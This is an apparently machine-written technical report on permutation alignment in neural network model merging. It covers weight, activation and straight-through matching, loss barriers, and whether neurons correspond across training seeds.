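# Permutation alignment in model merging as evidence that neurons correspond across training seeds

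## What it means for neurons to correspond, and how permutations enter

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit's behavior depends on numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Each training run starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order. These random choices make up the run's seed. Two runs with the same architecture and dataset but different seeds often reach nearly the same accuracy with quite different weights.

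Model merging combines trained networks by arithmetic on their weights, most simply by averaging them number by number. A plain average of networks trained from different seeds usually performs badly, but it often performs much better after one network's units are reordered to match the other's, a step called permutation alignment. If averaging unit 12 of one network with unit 40 of the other leaves a working network, the two units may do the same job. Whether they do matters to anyone who studies single units, because a unit that recurs across seeds reflects the task and the architecture, while one that does not may be an accident of one run.

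In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked to what extent networks with different initial weights learn the same features. They also remarked that solving the "neuron correspondence problem" before averaging might reduce the need for constant synchronisation when many machines train one model.

### Reordering a layer

"Neuron" here means one coordinate of a hidden layer's output, taken after the elementwise nonlinearity. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the same restricted definition for transformers. In a convolutional network, a neuron is one channel, as in Li and colleagues' work.

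A layer takes a vector z from the layer below and computes

z' = σ(Wz + b).

Each row of the matrix W holds the incoming weights of one neuron, and b holds one constant per neuron. The nonlinearity σ acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer multiplies z' by a matrix V, whose columns hold the neurons' outgoing weights.

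Now let P be a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so that multiplying a vector by P only reorders its entries. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give the three substitutions that reorder the neurons: W becomes PW, b becomes Pb, and V becomes VPᵀ. The signal that reaches the next layer is then

VPᵀσ(PWz + Pb) = VPᵀPσ(Wz + b) = Vσ(Wz + b).

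P moves outside σ because σ applies the same function to each coordinate separately. Pᵀ then cancels P, because the transpose of a permutation matrix is its inverse. The network's function is therefore unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry.

A layer of d neurons has d! orderings, and the counts multiply across layers. Ainsworth and colleagues estimate a total of about 10^3498 for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, and about 10^55109 for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The seed alone determines which of these equivalent versions a run reaches.

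According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the invertible matrices that can be moved through a ReLU are exactly those of the form PD, where P is a permutation and D multiplies each neuron by a positive number. A rotation that mixes neurons cannot. This is why it makes sense to ask about individual neurons. Without σ, any invertible matrix could replace P, and "neuron 12" would name an arbitrary axis. Positive rescaling remains as a second symmetry. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues set it aside in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), arguing that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training on small random batches, tends towards one balanced scaling but does not tend towards any particular ordering.

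### A network averaged with its own copy

A network with two neurons shows the difficulty. It takes one number x and has incoming weights 1 and −1, outgoing weights 1 and 1, and no constants. Its output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the outgoing weights and the output unchanged.

Averaging the two sets of weights gives incoming weights 0 and 0, so the merged network outputs zero for every x, although the original and the copy both compute |x|. At a fraction λ of the distance from the original to the copy, the incoming weights are (1 − 2λ) and −(1 − 2λ), so the output is |1 − 2λ|·|x|. A quarter of the way along, the output is half what it should be. Undoing the swap before averaging recovers the original network.

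Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), gives the same explanation for why naive averaging fails between independently trained networks. The networks may compute the same function but lie far apart in weight space because their neurons are in different orders. The toy case makes this explanation look a little stronger than it is, because its two networks compute exactly the same function, and two real training runs need not. Entezari and colleagues point out that large networks can agree on the training data while differing greatly on other inputs. Permutation symmetry explains how averaging can fail between networks that compute the same function, but whether reordering also repairs the average between networks that are only similar is an empirical question.

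### The loss barrier and the conjecture

Write L(θ) for the loss of a network with weights θ, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the data. Entezari and colleagues define the loss barrier between two networks as

B(θ₁, θ₂) = sup over α in [0, 1] of { L(αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1−α)L(θ₂)] }.

The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights exceeds the linear interpolation of the endpoint losses. For the absolute-value network with squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, both endpoints have loss 0 and the midpoint has loss 1, so the barrier is 1.

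*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses an older definition of the barrier, the highest error on the line minus the plain mean of the two endpoint errors. The two definitions agree when the endpoints are equally good but can differ when one network is worse. If the loss rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.6, the older definition gives a barrier of 0.2 and the newer one gives zero.

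Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is close to zero (a "mode" is a low-loss solution that training has reached). The cutoff is a convention. Frankle and colleagues, who compared copies of one network that shared their initial weights, accepted a rise in error below 2%. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, also call networks "essentially linearly connected" when a permutation lowers the barrier significantly, which is a much weaker criterion. A near-zero barrier describes the loss along only one line segment, so it doesn't show that the surrounding landscape is convex.

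Networks with different initial weights generally fail the test as trained. They might still pass it after a reordering, and *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes the search for such a reordering as the permutation method. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that a suitable reordering exists for most pairs. In their informal statement, most solutions that SGD finds belong to a set whose members, after suitable permutations, have no barrier between any two of them. The formal version carries conditions:

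- The network must be wide enough. The conjecture asserts that some minimum width exists, and does not say what it is.
- It concerns solutions that SGD finds, and holds for them with high probability, not without exception.
- The barrier is approximately zero, with no stated tolerance.

The restriction to SGD is necessary. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions, of a kind SGD does not produce, that no permutation connects.

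Sharma and colleagues noticed that the informal statement can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, each pair of networks has its own permutation. On the strong reading, each network has one permutation that works for all its partners. The formal conjecture is even more demanding. It says that a network's permutation can be chosen without looking at the partner, and that the reordered network must connect to every other network in the set, with those networks left as they were trained. Sharma and colleagues believe this goes beyond what Entezari and colleagues meant. People who cite the conjecture usually mean the weak reading.

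The conjecture is easier to support than to refute. Finding a good permutation proves that one exists, but failing to find one among 10^3498 candidates proves very little, since the search method may be at fault.

### Three claims a successful merge might support

The idea behind the conjecture, which Entezari and colleagues use as a simple model of real training, is that different seeds yield the same solution with its neurons shuffled. If that were literally true, every neuron would have an exact counterpart in every other network. But the conjecture requires only low barriers, which are compatible with at least three different situations.

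Neuron-level correspondence is the claim that matched neurons respond alike to inputs and have the same role in their networks. Both conditions are needed because two neurons could respond to the same inputs while one raises an output and the other lowers it.

Layer-level correspondence is the weaker claim that two layers carry the same information in similar directions, however the neurons divide it among themselves. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) gives a reason to count this as a kind of sameness. The next layer begins with an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), so it receives essentially the same information from groups of neurons whose activations differ only by an affine map. Li and colleagues describe a case in which layers can correspond even though their neurons don't match one to one. Suppose one network uses six filters to cover a set of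 variations in human faces and another uses five to cover the same set. A one-to-one matching must still give the sixth filter a partner, and that partner may have almost nothing to do with faces.

Compatibility under averaging is weaker still. It requires only that the averaged weights give a working network, regardless of what any neuron responds to.

A small calculation shows how far compatibility can stretch. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are never negative. One neuron copies x₁, the other copies x₂, and the output is their sum. Compare it with three alternatives, all with outgoing weights of 1:

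| Neurons of the other network | Relation to the original | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ and x₁ | same neurons, wrongly paired | 0 |
| 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ and 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ | same information, divided differently | 0 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ in both | only the sum survives | 0 |

Every one of these networks outputs x₁ + x₂, and so does its average with the original. In the middle row, a linear map still recovers the inputs (x₁ is three times one neuron minus twice the other), so the layers correspond although the neurons do not. In the last row, no linear map can recover the inputs, because nothing in the layer distinguishes x₁ from x₂. Averaging is harmless in all these cases because ReLU never cuts anything off on these inputs, so the layer behaves as a linear map with shared outgoing weights. A bad pairing produces a barrier only when it changes the averaged network's output, as it does in the absolute-value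 network, where the two neurons are active on opposite inputs and averaging with the swapped copy ruins the output.

### Neurons and features

A further complication is that many neurons do not stand for just one feature. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog" (Shi, Li and colleagues, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls a neuron polysemantic if it fires for many unrelated features, and traces the idea back to connectionist writing of 1981. A monosemantic neuron is active if and only if one particular feature is present.

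One source of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. Shi and colleagues note that rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes also makes neurons polysemantic, even when the layer has no more features than neurons. One feature can also be spread over several neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks in which a feature corresponds to a pair of neurons.

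Matched neurons may share only some of their features. Suppose a neuron in network A responds to dogs and to French text, and a neuron in network B responds to dogs and to bridges. Their activations will correlate because both respond to dogs, and a matching algorithm may pair them if it finds no better match. That pairing leaves the French text and bridge features unmatched. Conversely, two networks could represent identical features but mix them across neurons so differently that no permutation aligns the neurons. A pairing of neurons also pairs their features only when the neurons match almost exactly.

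### The inference and its rivals

This report examines the inference that two networks contain the same neurons if the barrier between them is low after matching. The inference assumes that averaging two neurons with different functions would ruin both. That is true for the absolute-value network but false for the network that adds its inputs, so the assumption needs separate evidence for trained networks. The methods already use part of this assumption. Ainsworth and colleagues motivate pairing neurons by their activity with the intuition that two models must learn similar features to accomplish the same task.

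If neurons correspond one by one, each should track its partner on fresh inputs, and clearly better than it tracks any other neuron in the layer. Replacing a single neuron with its partner should leave the network's behaviour nearly unchanged. Apart from duplicate neurons, one pairing should stand out from the rest. The pairings should also agree across three networks, so that going from A to B to C leads to the same neuron as going directly from A to C. This last prediction follows only when the matches are close, because two correlations of 0.9 guarantee a correlation of at least 0.62 between the neurons in A and C, while two correlations of 0.7 do not guarantee even a positive one. Low barriers do not guarantee this agreement either. Sharma and colleagues observe that two networks that each connect to a third, once permuted, need not connect to one another.

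If two layers corresponded as a whole but their individual neurons did not, many pairs of neurons would match poorly even though groups of neurons matched well. A linear map fitted from one layer to the other should then predict activations much better than the best permutation does.

If the networks are only compatible under averaging, low barriers should appear even where both the neuron matches and the fitted linear maps are poor. Very different permutations could give equally low barriers. Changes that make the networks more tolerant of averaging, such as wider layers, could lower the barrier without making the matched neurons more alike.

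## How activation matching and weight matching pair neurons

All of these predictions concern matched pairs of neurons, so testing them requires a rule for choosing the pairs. Ainsworth and colleagues describe three such rules. Activation matching compares how neurons respond to inputs, weight matching compares their weights, and straight-through matching searches for the permutation that gives the merged network the lowest loss. All three keep network A fixed and reorder the neurons of network B.

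### Activation matching

Activation matching treats each hidden layer separately, in four steps:

1. Run the same n inputs through both networks and record the layer's activations. This gives two tables, Z_A and Z_B, with one row per neuron and one column per input. In a convolutional layer, every position in an image supplies a further column.
2. Multiply the tables to get a d × d similarity matrix, S = Z_A Z_Bᵀ. Its entry S_ij is the product of the activations of neuron i in A and neuron j in B, summed over the inputs.
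3. Pick one entry from each row and each column so that the total is as large as possible. The choice defines a permutation matrix P.
4. Reorder network B. With P_ℓ for layer ℓ and P_ℓ₋₁ for the layer below, the weights W_ℓ become P_ℓ W_ℓ P_ℓ₋₁ᵀ and the constants b_ℓ become P_ℓ b_ℓ.

The total in step 3 comes from a least-squares problem. Ainsworth and colleagues look for the permutation that brings B's activations as close as possible to A's:

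P = argmin Σₖ ‖z_k^A − P z_k^B‖² = argmax ⟨P, S⟩,

where z_k is the layer's activation vector on input k and ⟨P, S⟩ is the sum of the entries of S that P selects. The two forms are equivalent because reordering a vector does not change its length. When the square is expanded, only the cross term depends on P.

Choosing the entries is a linear assignment problem. There are d! permutations, too many to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm, which *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) credits to Harold Kuhn in 1955, finds the exact optimum in polynomial time. It minimizes total dissimilarity instead of maximizing total similarity. Subtracting a constant from a whole row or column changes every permutation's total by the same amount, so it doesn't change which permutation is best. The algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns this way until no entry is negative and it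 can pick exactly one zero from each row and column.

The absolute-value network from the previous section is a simple example of activation matching. On the inputs 1 and −1, the original's neurons have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the swapped copy's have (0, 1) and (1, 0). The similarity matrix is [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. Keeping the copy's neurons in order gives a total similarity of 0 and swapping them gives 2, so activation matching undoes the swap.

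Reordering the neurons in one layer does not change the activations of any other layer, so each layer's matching problem can be solved exactly and independently, in any order.

A common variant replaces S with a matrix of correlations. The two versions differ in a way that one can write down exactly. If neuron i has mean activation μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, and ρ_ij is the correlation between neuron i in A and neuron j in B, then

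S_ij / n = ρ_ij σ_i σ_j + μ_i μ_j.

Correlation matching uses ρ_ij alone. Least-squares matching gives more weight to neurons whose activations vary a lot, and its second term favours pairing neurons that both have high average activation, whether or not they respond to the same inputs. Least-squares matching is also sensitive to the positive rescaling described earlier, because doubling a neuron's activations doubles a row or column of S but leaves the correlations unchanged.

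Ainsworth and colleagues found that matching by least squares and matching by correlation worked equally well for merging, and preferred least squares because they considered it more principled and easier to implement. Li and colleagues, who wanted to compare neurons rather than merge networks, chose correlation because it does not depend on scale. When they repeated their matching with mutual information, which also captures non-linear dependence, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. Correlation is more useful for studying correspondence, since a value of 0.9 means the same thing whether a neuron's activations are small or large.

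### Weight matching

Weight matching uses no inputs at all. If two first-layer neurons have the same incoming weights and the same constant, they compute the same thing, so similar weights are a reason to pair them. Ainsworth and colleagues extend this idea to the whole network and look for the reordering π of network B that brings its full list of weights closest to A's:

argmin ‖Θ_A − π(Θ_B)‖² = argmax Θ_A · π(Θ_B).

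Written out for a network with L weight matrices, and leaving out the constants, the quantity to maximise is

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨W_Lᴬ, W_LᴮP_L₋₁ᵀ⟩.

Every term except the first and last contains two permutations. Each row of W₂ lists one second-layer neuron's weights on the first-layer neurons. Comparing a row in A with one in B makes sense only if each position refers to the same first-layer neuron in both, which depends on P₁. The choice of P₁ depends on P₂, because a first-layer neuron's outgoing weights follow the order of the second-layer neurons.

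Weight matching can be solved exactly for networks with one hidden layer, because the inputs and outputs stay in the same order across seeds. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights form a signature that can be compared directly between networks, and solving a single linear assignment problem gives the best matching. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) uses this method on networks with 1,024 and 256 hidden neurons, whose signatures contain 2,822 and 773 numbers respectively. It matches each seed's network to an average of all the networks instead of choosing one as the reference.

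Ainsworth and colleagues prove that weight matching is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof starts from the quadratic assignment problem, a hard problem in which one permutation acts on both the rows and the columns of a matrix, whereas weight matching allows a different permutation for each. They add a large multiple of the identity matrix to one of the problem's two matrices and subtract it from the other, which makes any solution with two different permutations score worse than every solution with a single one. A fast algorithm for weight matching would therefore also solve the quadratic assignment problem. This is a worst-case result, and particular pairs of trained networks may be much easier to match.

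Their practical algorithm is coordinate descent, which improves one layer at a time:

1. Start with every permutation equal to the identity.
2. Visit the hidden layers in random order. At layer ℓ, hold the other permutations fixed and compute S_ℓ = W_ℓᴬ P_ℓ₋₁ (W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ + (W_ℓ₊₁ᴬ)ᵀ P_ℓ₊₁ W_ℓ₊₁ᴮ.
3. Solve the linear assignment problem for S_ℓ and replace P_ℓ with the solution.
4. Repeat until no layer changes.

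One part of S_ℓ compares the neurons' incoming weights, and the other compares their outgoing weights. The procedure must stop because each change raises the total and there are only finitely many permutations. When it stops, changing any one layer's permutation would not raise the total, although changing several together still might.

#### A worked example

Ainsworth and colleagues use an example to show why the algorithm compares both the incoming and outgoing weights of neurons. Two networks have identical first layers, each with two neurons that multiply a positive input x by 1 and 1 + ε, where ε is tiny. But network A outputs only the first neuron's value, x, while network B outputs only the second's, (1 + ε)x.

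A method that makes a single pass through the network from the input and compares only incoming weights will pair neurons with identical incoming weights. It therefore matches A's used neuron with B's unused one, and the merged network outputs about x/2. Coordinate descent also compares outgoing weights, so it ends up pairing the two used neurons, and the merged network outputs (1 + ε/2)x.

Activation matching gives a third result. In the first layer it pairs the neurons that respond identically, which is the opposite of weight matching's pairing. In the second layer it pairs the neurons that carry the signal. Averaging again gives (1 + ε/2)x. The two methods match different first-layer neurons, but their merged networks are equally good because the two neurons are so similar that either pairing works.

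#### How reliable the search is

One can test weight matching by shuffling a network's neurons and checking whether the algorithm recovers their original order. In a handful of trials, Ainsworth and colleagues recovered the order exactly within three or four passes over the layers. Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) ran the test on several architectures in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, and weight matching recovered every permutation with 100% precision. One of their networks had random, untrained weights, so success on the test doesn't require learned features. These results show that the algorithm works when every neuron has an exact copy, but they don't show whether neurons in separately trained networks have close counterparts.

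The search is less reliable between separately trained networks. Horioka and colleagues studied neural radiance fields (NeRFs), small networks that each store one three-dimensional scene in their weights. They describe the similarities between independently trained NeRFs as ambiguous and noisy, and argue that an early wrong choice in one layer can spread to others. Their method also uses only the weights, but it keeps the matches soft at first and sharpens them gradually. The permutations it found gave better merged networks than weight matching did. Weight matching can therefore give a poor result because its search missed a better permutation.

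The random layer order also matters. Crisostomi reran weight matching on the same pairs of networks, changing only this order, and reports that the merged network's accuracy varied by up to 10%. The algorithm must have returned different pairings on different runs. If each neuron had one clear counterpart, one would expect every run to return the same pairing.

Crisostomi also composed weight matchings around a loop of three networks, from A to B to C and back to A. If the matchings agreed, every neuron would return to its starting place, and the distance between the reordered copy of A and the original would be zero. The distance was about 41. This counts against a unique correspondence, though we can't tell from it how many neurons moved or whether they only swapped with near-duplicates. To fix this, he matches every network to a common reference ordering, which guarantees that all neurons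 return to their starting places. They would return even if the pairings were random, so this is not evidence that neurons correspond.

### Straight-through matching

Straight-through matching optimises the merged network directly. Ainsworth and colleagues introduce a set of free weights, Θ̃, and minimise

L(½(Θ_A + proj(Θ̃))),

where proj(Θ̃) is the reordering of network B closest to Θ̃. Permutations are discrete, so a tiny change in Θ̃ usually leaves proj(Θ̃) unchanged and the true gradient carries no useful information. A device called a straight-through estimator gets round this. Each step of the search works as follows:

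1. Find the reordering of B closest to Θ̃, using the coordinate-descent algorithm from weight matching.
2. Average the reordered network with A and compute the loss on a batch of data.
3. Compute the gradient as if the projection in step 1 were not there, and use it to adjust Θ̃.

The search starts from Θ̃ = Θ_A, so its first reordering is the weight-matching solution. Later steps change that solution wherever doing so lowers the loss.

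This procedure selects a permutation because the averaged network performs well, without ever comparing the neurons it pairs. A low loss at the midpoint is therefore partly a result of the selection. It is weaker evidence that neurons correspond than the same loss reached by activation or weight matching, neither of which evaluates the merged network while choosing pairs.

### What the methods need and what they cost

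| | Activation matching | Weight matching | Straight-through matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | similar responses | similar incoming and outgoing weights, given the pairing of neighbouring layers | low loss at the midpoint |
| Data | inputs, without labels | none | whatever the loss requires, such as labelled images |
| Search | exact in each layer | stops at a local optimum | guided by approximate gradients |
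| Main cost | up to one pass over the training data, then one assignment per layer | several assignments per layer | a training loop with a matching at every step |

Weight matching took Ainsworth and colleagues 3 seconds for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, 33 seconds for ResNet50, and 194 seconds for a ResNet20 with every layer widened 32-fold. They report that straight-through matching needs much more computation, although it gave the best merged networks in their experiments. In the NeRF experiments of Horioka and colleagues, however, activation matching produced clearly better merged networks than either of the other two methods, but it required sampling camera positions and rays to obtain the activations.

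The two methods also test different aspects of neuron correspondence. Activation matching compares neurons' responses and ignores how the next layer uses them. Weight matching compares weights, including the outgoing ones, which are closer to a neuron's role, but that comparison depends on a pairing of the next layer's neurons that may be wrong. A pair found by both methods is therefore better evidence of correspondence than a pair found by only one.

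### What an assignment leaves out

An assignment always gives every neuron a partner, even one with no real counterpart, so the sixth face filter in Li and colleagues' example is matched however poor the fit. When layers differ in size, the usual remedy is to add dummy neurons to the smaller one until the sizes are equal, as *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* describes. The dummies absorb the surplus neurons of the larger layer, but every neuron of the smaller layer still gets a real partner. Adding spare dummies to both layers, with a moderate penalty for matching to them, would let poor matches drop out, but someone would have to decide how poor a match must be before it is dropped.

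*PLeaS* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2024) computes a full matching but merges only the k closest pairs in a layer of d neurons, keeping the remaining neurons of both networks separate. The merged layer then has 2d − k neurons, or 624 if d = 512 and k = 400. But k depends on how large the merged network can be, not on a test of whether the neurons correspond. The discarded pairs also influence which pairs are merged, because the full matching pairs all the neurons together and gives each only one partner.

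This competition leads to another problem. An assignment maximises a total, and the best total can separate two neurons that are each other's best match. Take two neurons in each network, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A1 and B1 are each other's best match, with a score of 0.9, but pairing them leaves A2 with B2, which score only 0.1, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the algorithm chooses those pairs. Both pairs have high scores, and the output doesn't show that the algorithm split the best pair in the table.

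If these numbers are correlations, A1 and A2 must correlate with each other at 0.46 or more, because both correlate strongly with B1. The same holds for B1 and B2. Splits of this kind are therefore most likely among groups of similar neurons within one layer. Looking up each neuron's best partner without the one-to-one rule, as Li and colleagues also did, reveals them.

The assignment also looks the same whether the chosen permutation scored much better than every alternative or only slightly better than thousands of them, so anyone who wants to claim that a pairing is unique has to measure that margin separately.

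### The correlation that chance alone produces

Since the algorithm searches for high similarities, it will find some even between unrelated layers. Suppose that every neuron in A is unrelated to every neuron in B, and that we record both on n independent inputs. The measured correlation between a neuron in A and a neuron in B will approximately follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n.

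Each neuron in A has d candidates in B. The chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/2), so among d candidates the expected number above t is at most d·e^(−t²/2). This bound falls to one when t = √(2 ln d). The best of the d correlations is therefore about

√(2 ln d / n).

For d = 512 and n = 1,000, this gives 0.11. The formula is exact only in the limit of large d, and here it slightly overestimates the true average, which is nearer 0.10.

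The one-to-one rule hardly lowers this figure in large layers, even though it prevents some neurons from being paired with their best match. *Gaussian Assignment Process* (2021) proves that the best total in an n × n table of independent standard normal numbers grows like n√(2 log n), so the average matched entry is, to leading order, as large as if every row were matched to its largest entry. Even a simple greedy procedure reaches this rate. The single best pair in the table has a higher correlation still. *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (2011) shows that the largest correlation among p independent variables approaches 2√(log p / n), where n is now the number of samples. The same reasoning gives about 0.16 for the best pair between two layers of 512 neurons on 1,000 inputs.

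*Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field* (2020) finds that near-optimal assignments are a vanishingly small share of all assignments even when the table contains only noise. The fact that very few permutations score nearly as well as the best is therefore not evidence that neurons correspond.

The chance level falls as inputs are added, to about 0.035 with 10,000. In a convolutional layer, the effective n is smaller than the number of recorded activations because neighbouring positions in an image are not independent. Weight matching has a similar chance level, with the number of weights per neuron in place of n. If the weights were independent and of similar size, the highest similarity expected by chance would be about 0.12 for a signature of 773 numbers and a layer of 256 neurons. More data would not lower this figure, because the architecture fixes the number of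 weights.

### Why the real baseline is higher

The calculation assumes that the neurons in A and B are unrelated, but both networks receive the same inputs. For example, if many neurons in both respond more strongly to high-contrast images, their activations will correlate even when they detect quite different patterns. Suppose a shared factor accounts for 30% of every neuron's variance, always with the same sign, and the rest is unrelated. Then any neuron in A correlates at 0.3 with any neuron in B. With 1,000 inputs, the highest correlation among 512 candidates is a little under 0.4, and with unlimited inputs it falls to 0.3 instead of zero.

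Only structure that the two networks share raises the baseline, not correlation within one network. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) shows that the distribution of the largest chance correlation between one variable and many unrelated ones depends on how the many correlate among themselves. If B's neurons are near-copies of one another, there are fewer independent chances of a lucky match, so the best chance correlation is lower.

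In Li and colleagues' data, the two baselines differ by a factor of about twenty. The formula gives 0.014 for 96 unrelated neurons and 50,000 independent images, but the least matchable neurons in the first layer still had a best correlation of about 0.3. Li and colleagues took these neurons to have no real counterpart, so a correlation far above the chance level can still be a failed match.

Several shared factors raise the baseline further. Suppose every neuron in both layers is a random mixture of the same ten uncorrelated factors. The layers carry the same information, so they correspond as layers, but no neuron in A has a true counterpart in B. The best of 512 candidates will still typically correlate with a given neuron at about 0.8, because 512 random directions cover a ten-dimensional space fairly well. With a hundred factors, this correlation falls to about 0.3.

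A high matched correlation is therefore poor evidence of neuron-level correspondence unless something rules out this explanation. Choosing partners on one set of inputs and measuring their correlation on another removes chance matches, but not the effect of shared factors. Comparing the best candidate with the second-best is more informative. A neuron with a single true counterpart should correlate much more strongly with that partner than with any other, but in the ten-factor example the second-best candidate typically reaches about 0.76, close to the best.

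## Loss after averaging matched networks

Shared factors can raise the correlation between neurons that have no real counterparts, so a pairing needs a test other than correlation, such as merging. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, earlier work had removed the loss barrier only between networks with a single hidden layer. Their 2022 experiments extended the test to deeper networks and harder data.

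### The first experiments

In every experiment, Ainsworth and colleagues trained networks A and B from different initial weights, with the data in a different order, and reordered B's neurons by one of the three matching methods. They then measured the loss at points along the straight line from A to the reordered B.

The easiest task was MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The networks were plain, with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. All three matching methods brought the barrier to zero, although activation matching did slightly worse than the other two. After weight matching or straight-through matching, the test loss along the line was convex, and the merged network had a lower test loss than either A or B.

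CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks trained on it were convolutional and used either VGG-16, a plain stack of layers, or ResNet20, which adds connections that skip over layers. At standard width, a clear loss barrier remained after weight matching. The barrier shrank as every hidden layer was widened by the same factor, called the width multiplier, and it reached zero between very wide ResNet20s. To the authors' knowledge, this was the first zero barrier between independently trained ResNets.

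The hardest task was ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand classes. The two networks were ResNet50s of standard width, one downloaded and the other trained by the researchers. Matching them lowered the barrier by 67% compared with plain averaging. The merged network classified 51.01% of images correctly.

That last figure depended heavily on the choice of pairing. An older method by Singh and Jaggi, which makes one pass through the layers and compares only incoming weights, gave a merged network with 1.38% accuracy on the same task. When Ainsworth and colleagues stopped their own weight matching after one pass, accuracy was about 7%. Averaging at standard width therefore works only with some pairings, and the barrier an algorithm finds is only an upper limit on the lowest barrier any permutation could give.

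Straight-through matching gave the lowest loss barriers, but weight matching came close without using any data. This suggests that similarity between weights helps identify which neurons can be averaged.

### Lower loss with more mistakes

A zero barrier sounds as if the merged network does everything that the original networks did. The detailed MNIST results show otherwise. Ainsworth and colleagues extended weight matching to several networks by repeatedly averaging some of them and matching a network left out of the average to the result. They merged five plain networks this way:

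| | Mean of the five networks | Merged network |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.000 | 0.014 |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 99.52% |
| Test loss | 0.129 | 0.073 |
| Test accuracy | 98.60% | 98.31% |

The test loss fell by 43%, but the merged network made about a fifth more mistakes on the test images. It also misclassified roughly one in 200 training images, although each of the five networks had classified essentially all the training images correctly.

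A network that makes a few more mistakes can still have a lower loss if it makes them with less confidence, because the usual loss for classifiers penalises confident mistakes heavily. The merged network's probabilities were better calibrated, meaning that they were closer to how often its predictions were right. Averaging can therefore do some damage even when the barrier in test loss is zero or negative, so it is useful to check the barrier in classification error as well.

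The same caution applies to their merge of networks trained on different data. They split CIFAR-100 into two disjoint parts, one with 20% of the examples from classes 0–49 and 80% of those from classes 50–99, and the other with the reverse. They trained one ResNet20 on each part and merged the two with weight matching, which needs no access to either dataset. On the combined data, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy. An ensemble, which runs both networks and combines their outputs, performed better, as did a single network trained on all the data.

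This result shows that matching can work when the two networks were trained on different examples in different proportions. But both were trained on all hundred classes, so each could be expected to learn features for all of them. The lower loss also doesn't prove that the merged network combined what the two had learned separately, since better calibration could account for much of the reduction.

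### Width

The dependence on width has at least three explanations, with different implications for whether neurons correspond across seeds. Ainsworth and colleagues offer two: their algorithms may miss good permutations between narrow networks, or narrow networks may be related by something other than a permutation.

They favour a version of the second explanation. They hypothesise that a linear map, which need not be a permutation, connects the activations of corresponding layers in separately trained networks, and that at infinite width some of the linear maps that do this are permutations. In this report's terms, standard networks would then correspond layer by layer, and only extremely wide ones would correspond neuron by neuron. The third possibility is that averaging harms wide networks less, which experiments without matching can test.

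They also suggest that a network needs enough capacity, especially width, for the complexity of its data. This fits the ImageNet result, but it doesn't explain why their methods failed, as they report, for VGG networks on MNIST, since VGG is a large architecture and MNIST is an easy task. They also report a failure on ConvNeXt, an image architecture with unusually few permutation symmetries because many of its filters each process only one channel.

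### Training time and simultaneous connectivity

Ainsworth and colleagues also tried to match partly trained networks. With plain networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found no linear connectivity early in training, and the loss barrier fell only gradually. They concluded that connectivity emerges through training.

Sharma and colleagues found that the failure occurs at least partly because the search misses good permutations that exist. They trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, matched them at the end of training, and applied the resulting permutation to checkpoints saved during training. Without matching, the error barrier between the trained networks was around 70 percentage points. With the final permutation, it was between 3 and 8 points at every stage of training. Weight matching applied directly to the checkpoints failed until about epoch 80.

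The likely reason is that weight matching relies on large weights, which appear late in training. When Sharma and colleagues removed the smallest weights before matching, the result hardly changed, but removing weights at random made it worse. Layers near the input became matchable sooner than deeper layers.

They call this property simultaneous connectivity, meaning that one permutation connects two sequences of networks at every step. Neuron-level correspondence would predict this. A neuron keeps its position in the network throughout training, so two neurons that end up with the same role should also have been good matches while that role was forming. The earliest checkpoints are weak evidence, though, because networks that have barely learned the task have little accuracy to lose when averaged.

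A further experiment extends the result beyond a single pair of training runs. Each network was copied partway through training, and the copies were then trained with the data in new orders. If the copies were made after about the fifth epoch, the permutation computed for the original pair also aligned the copies, although they were not used to compute it.

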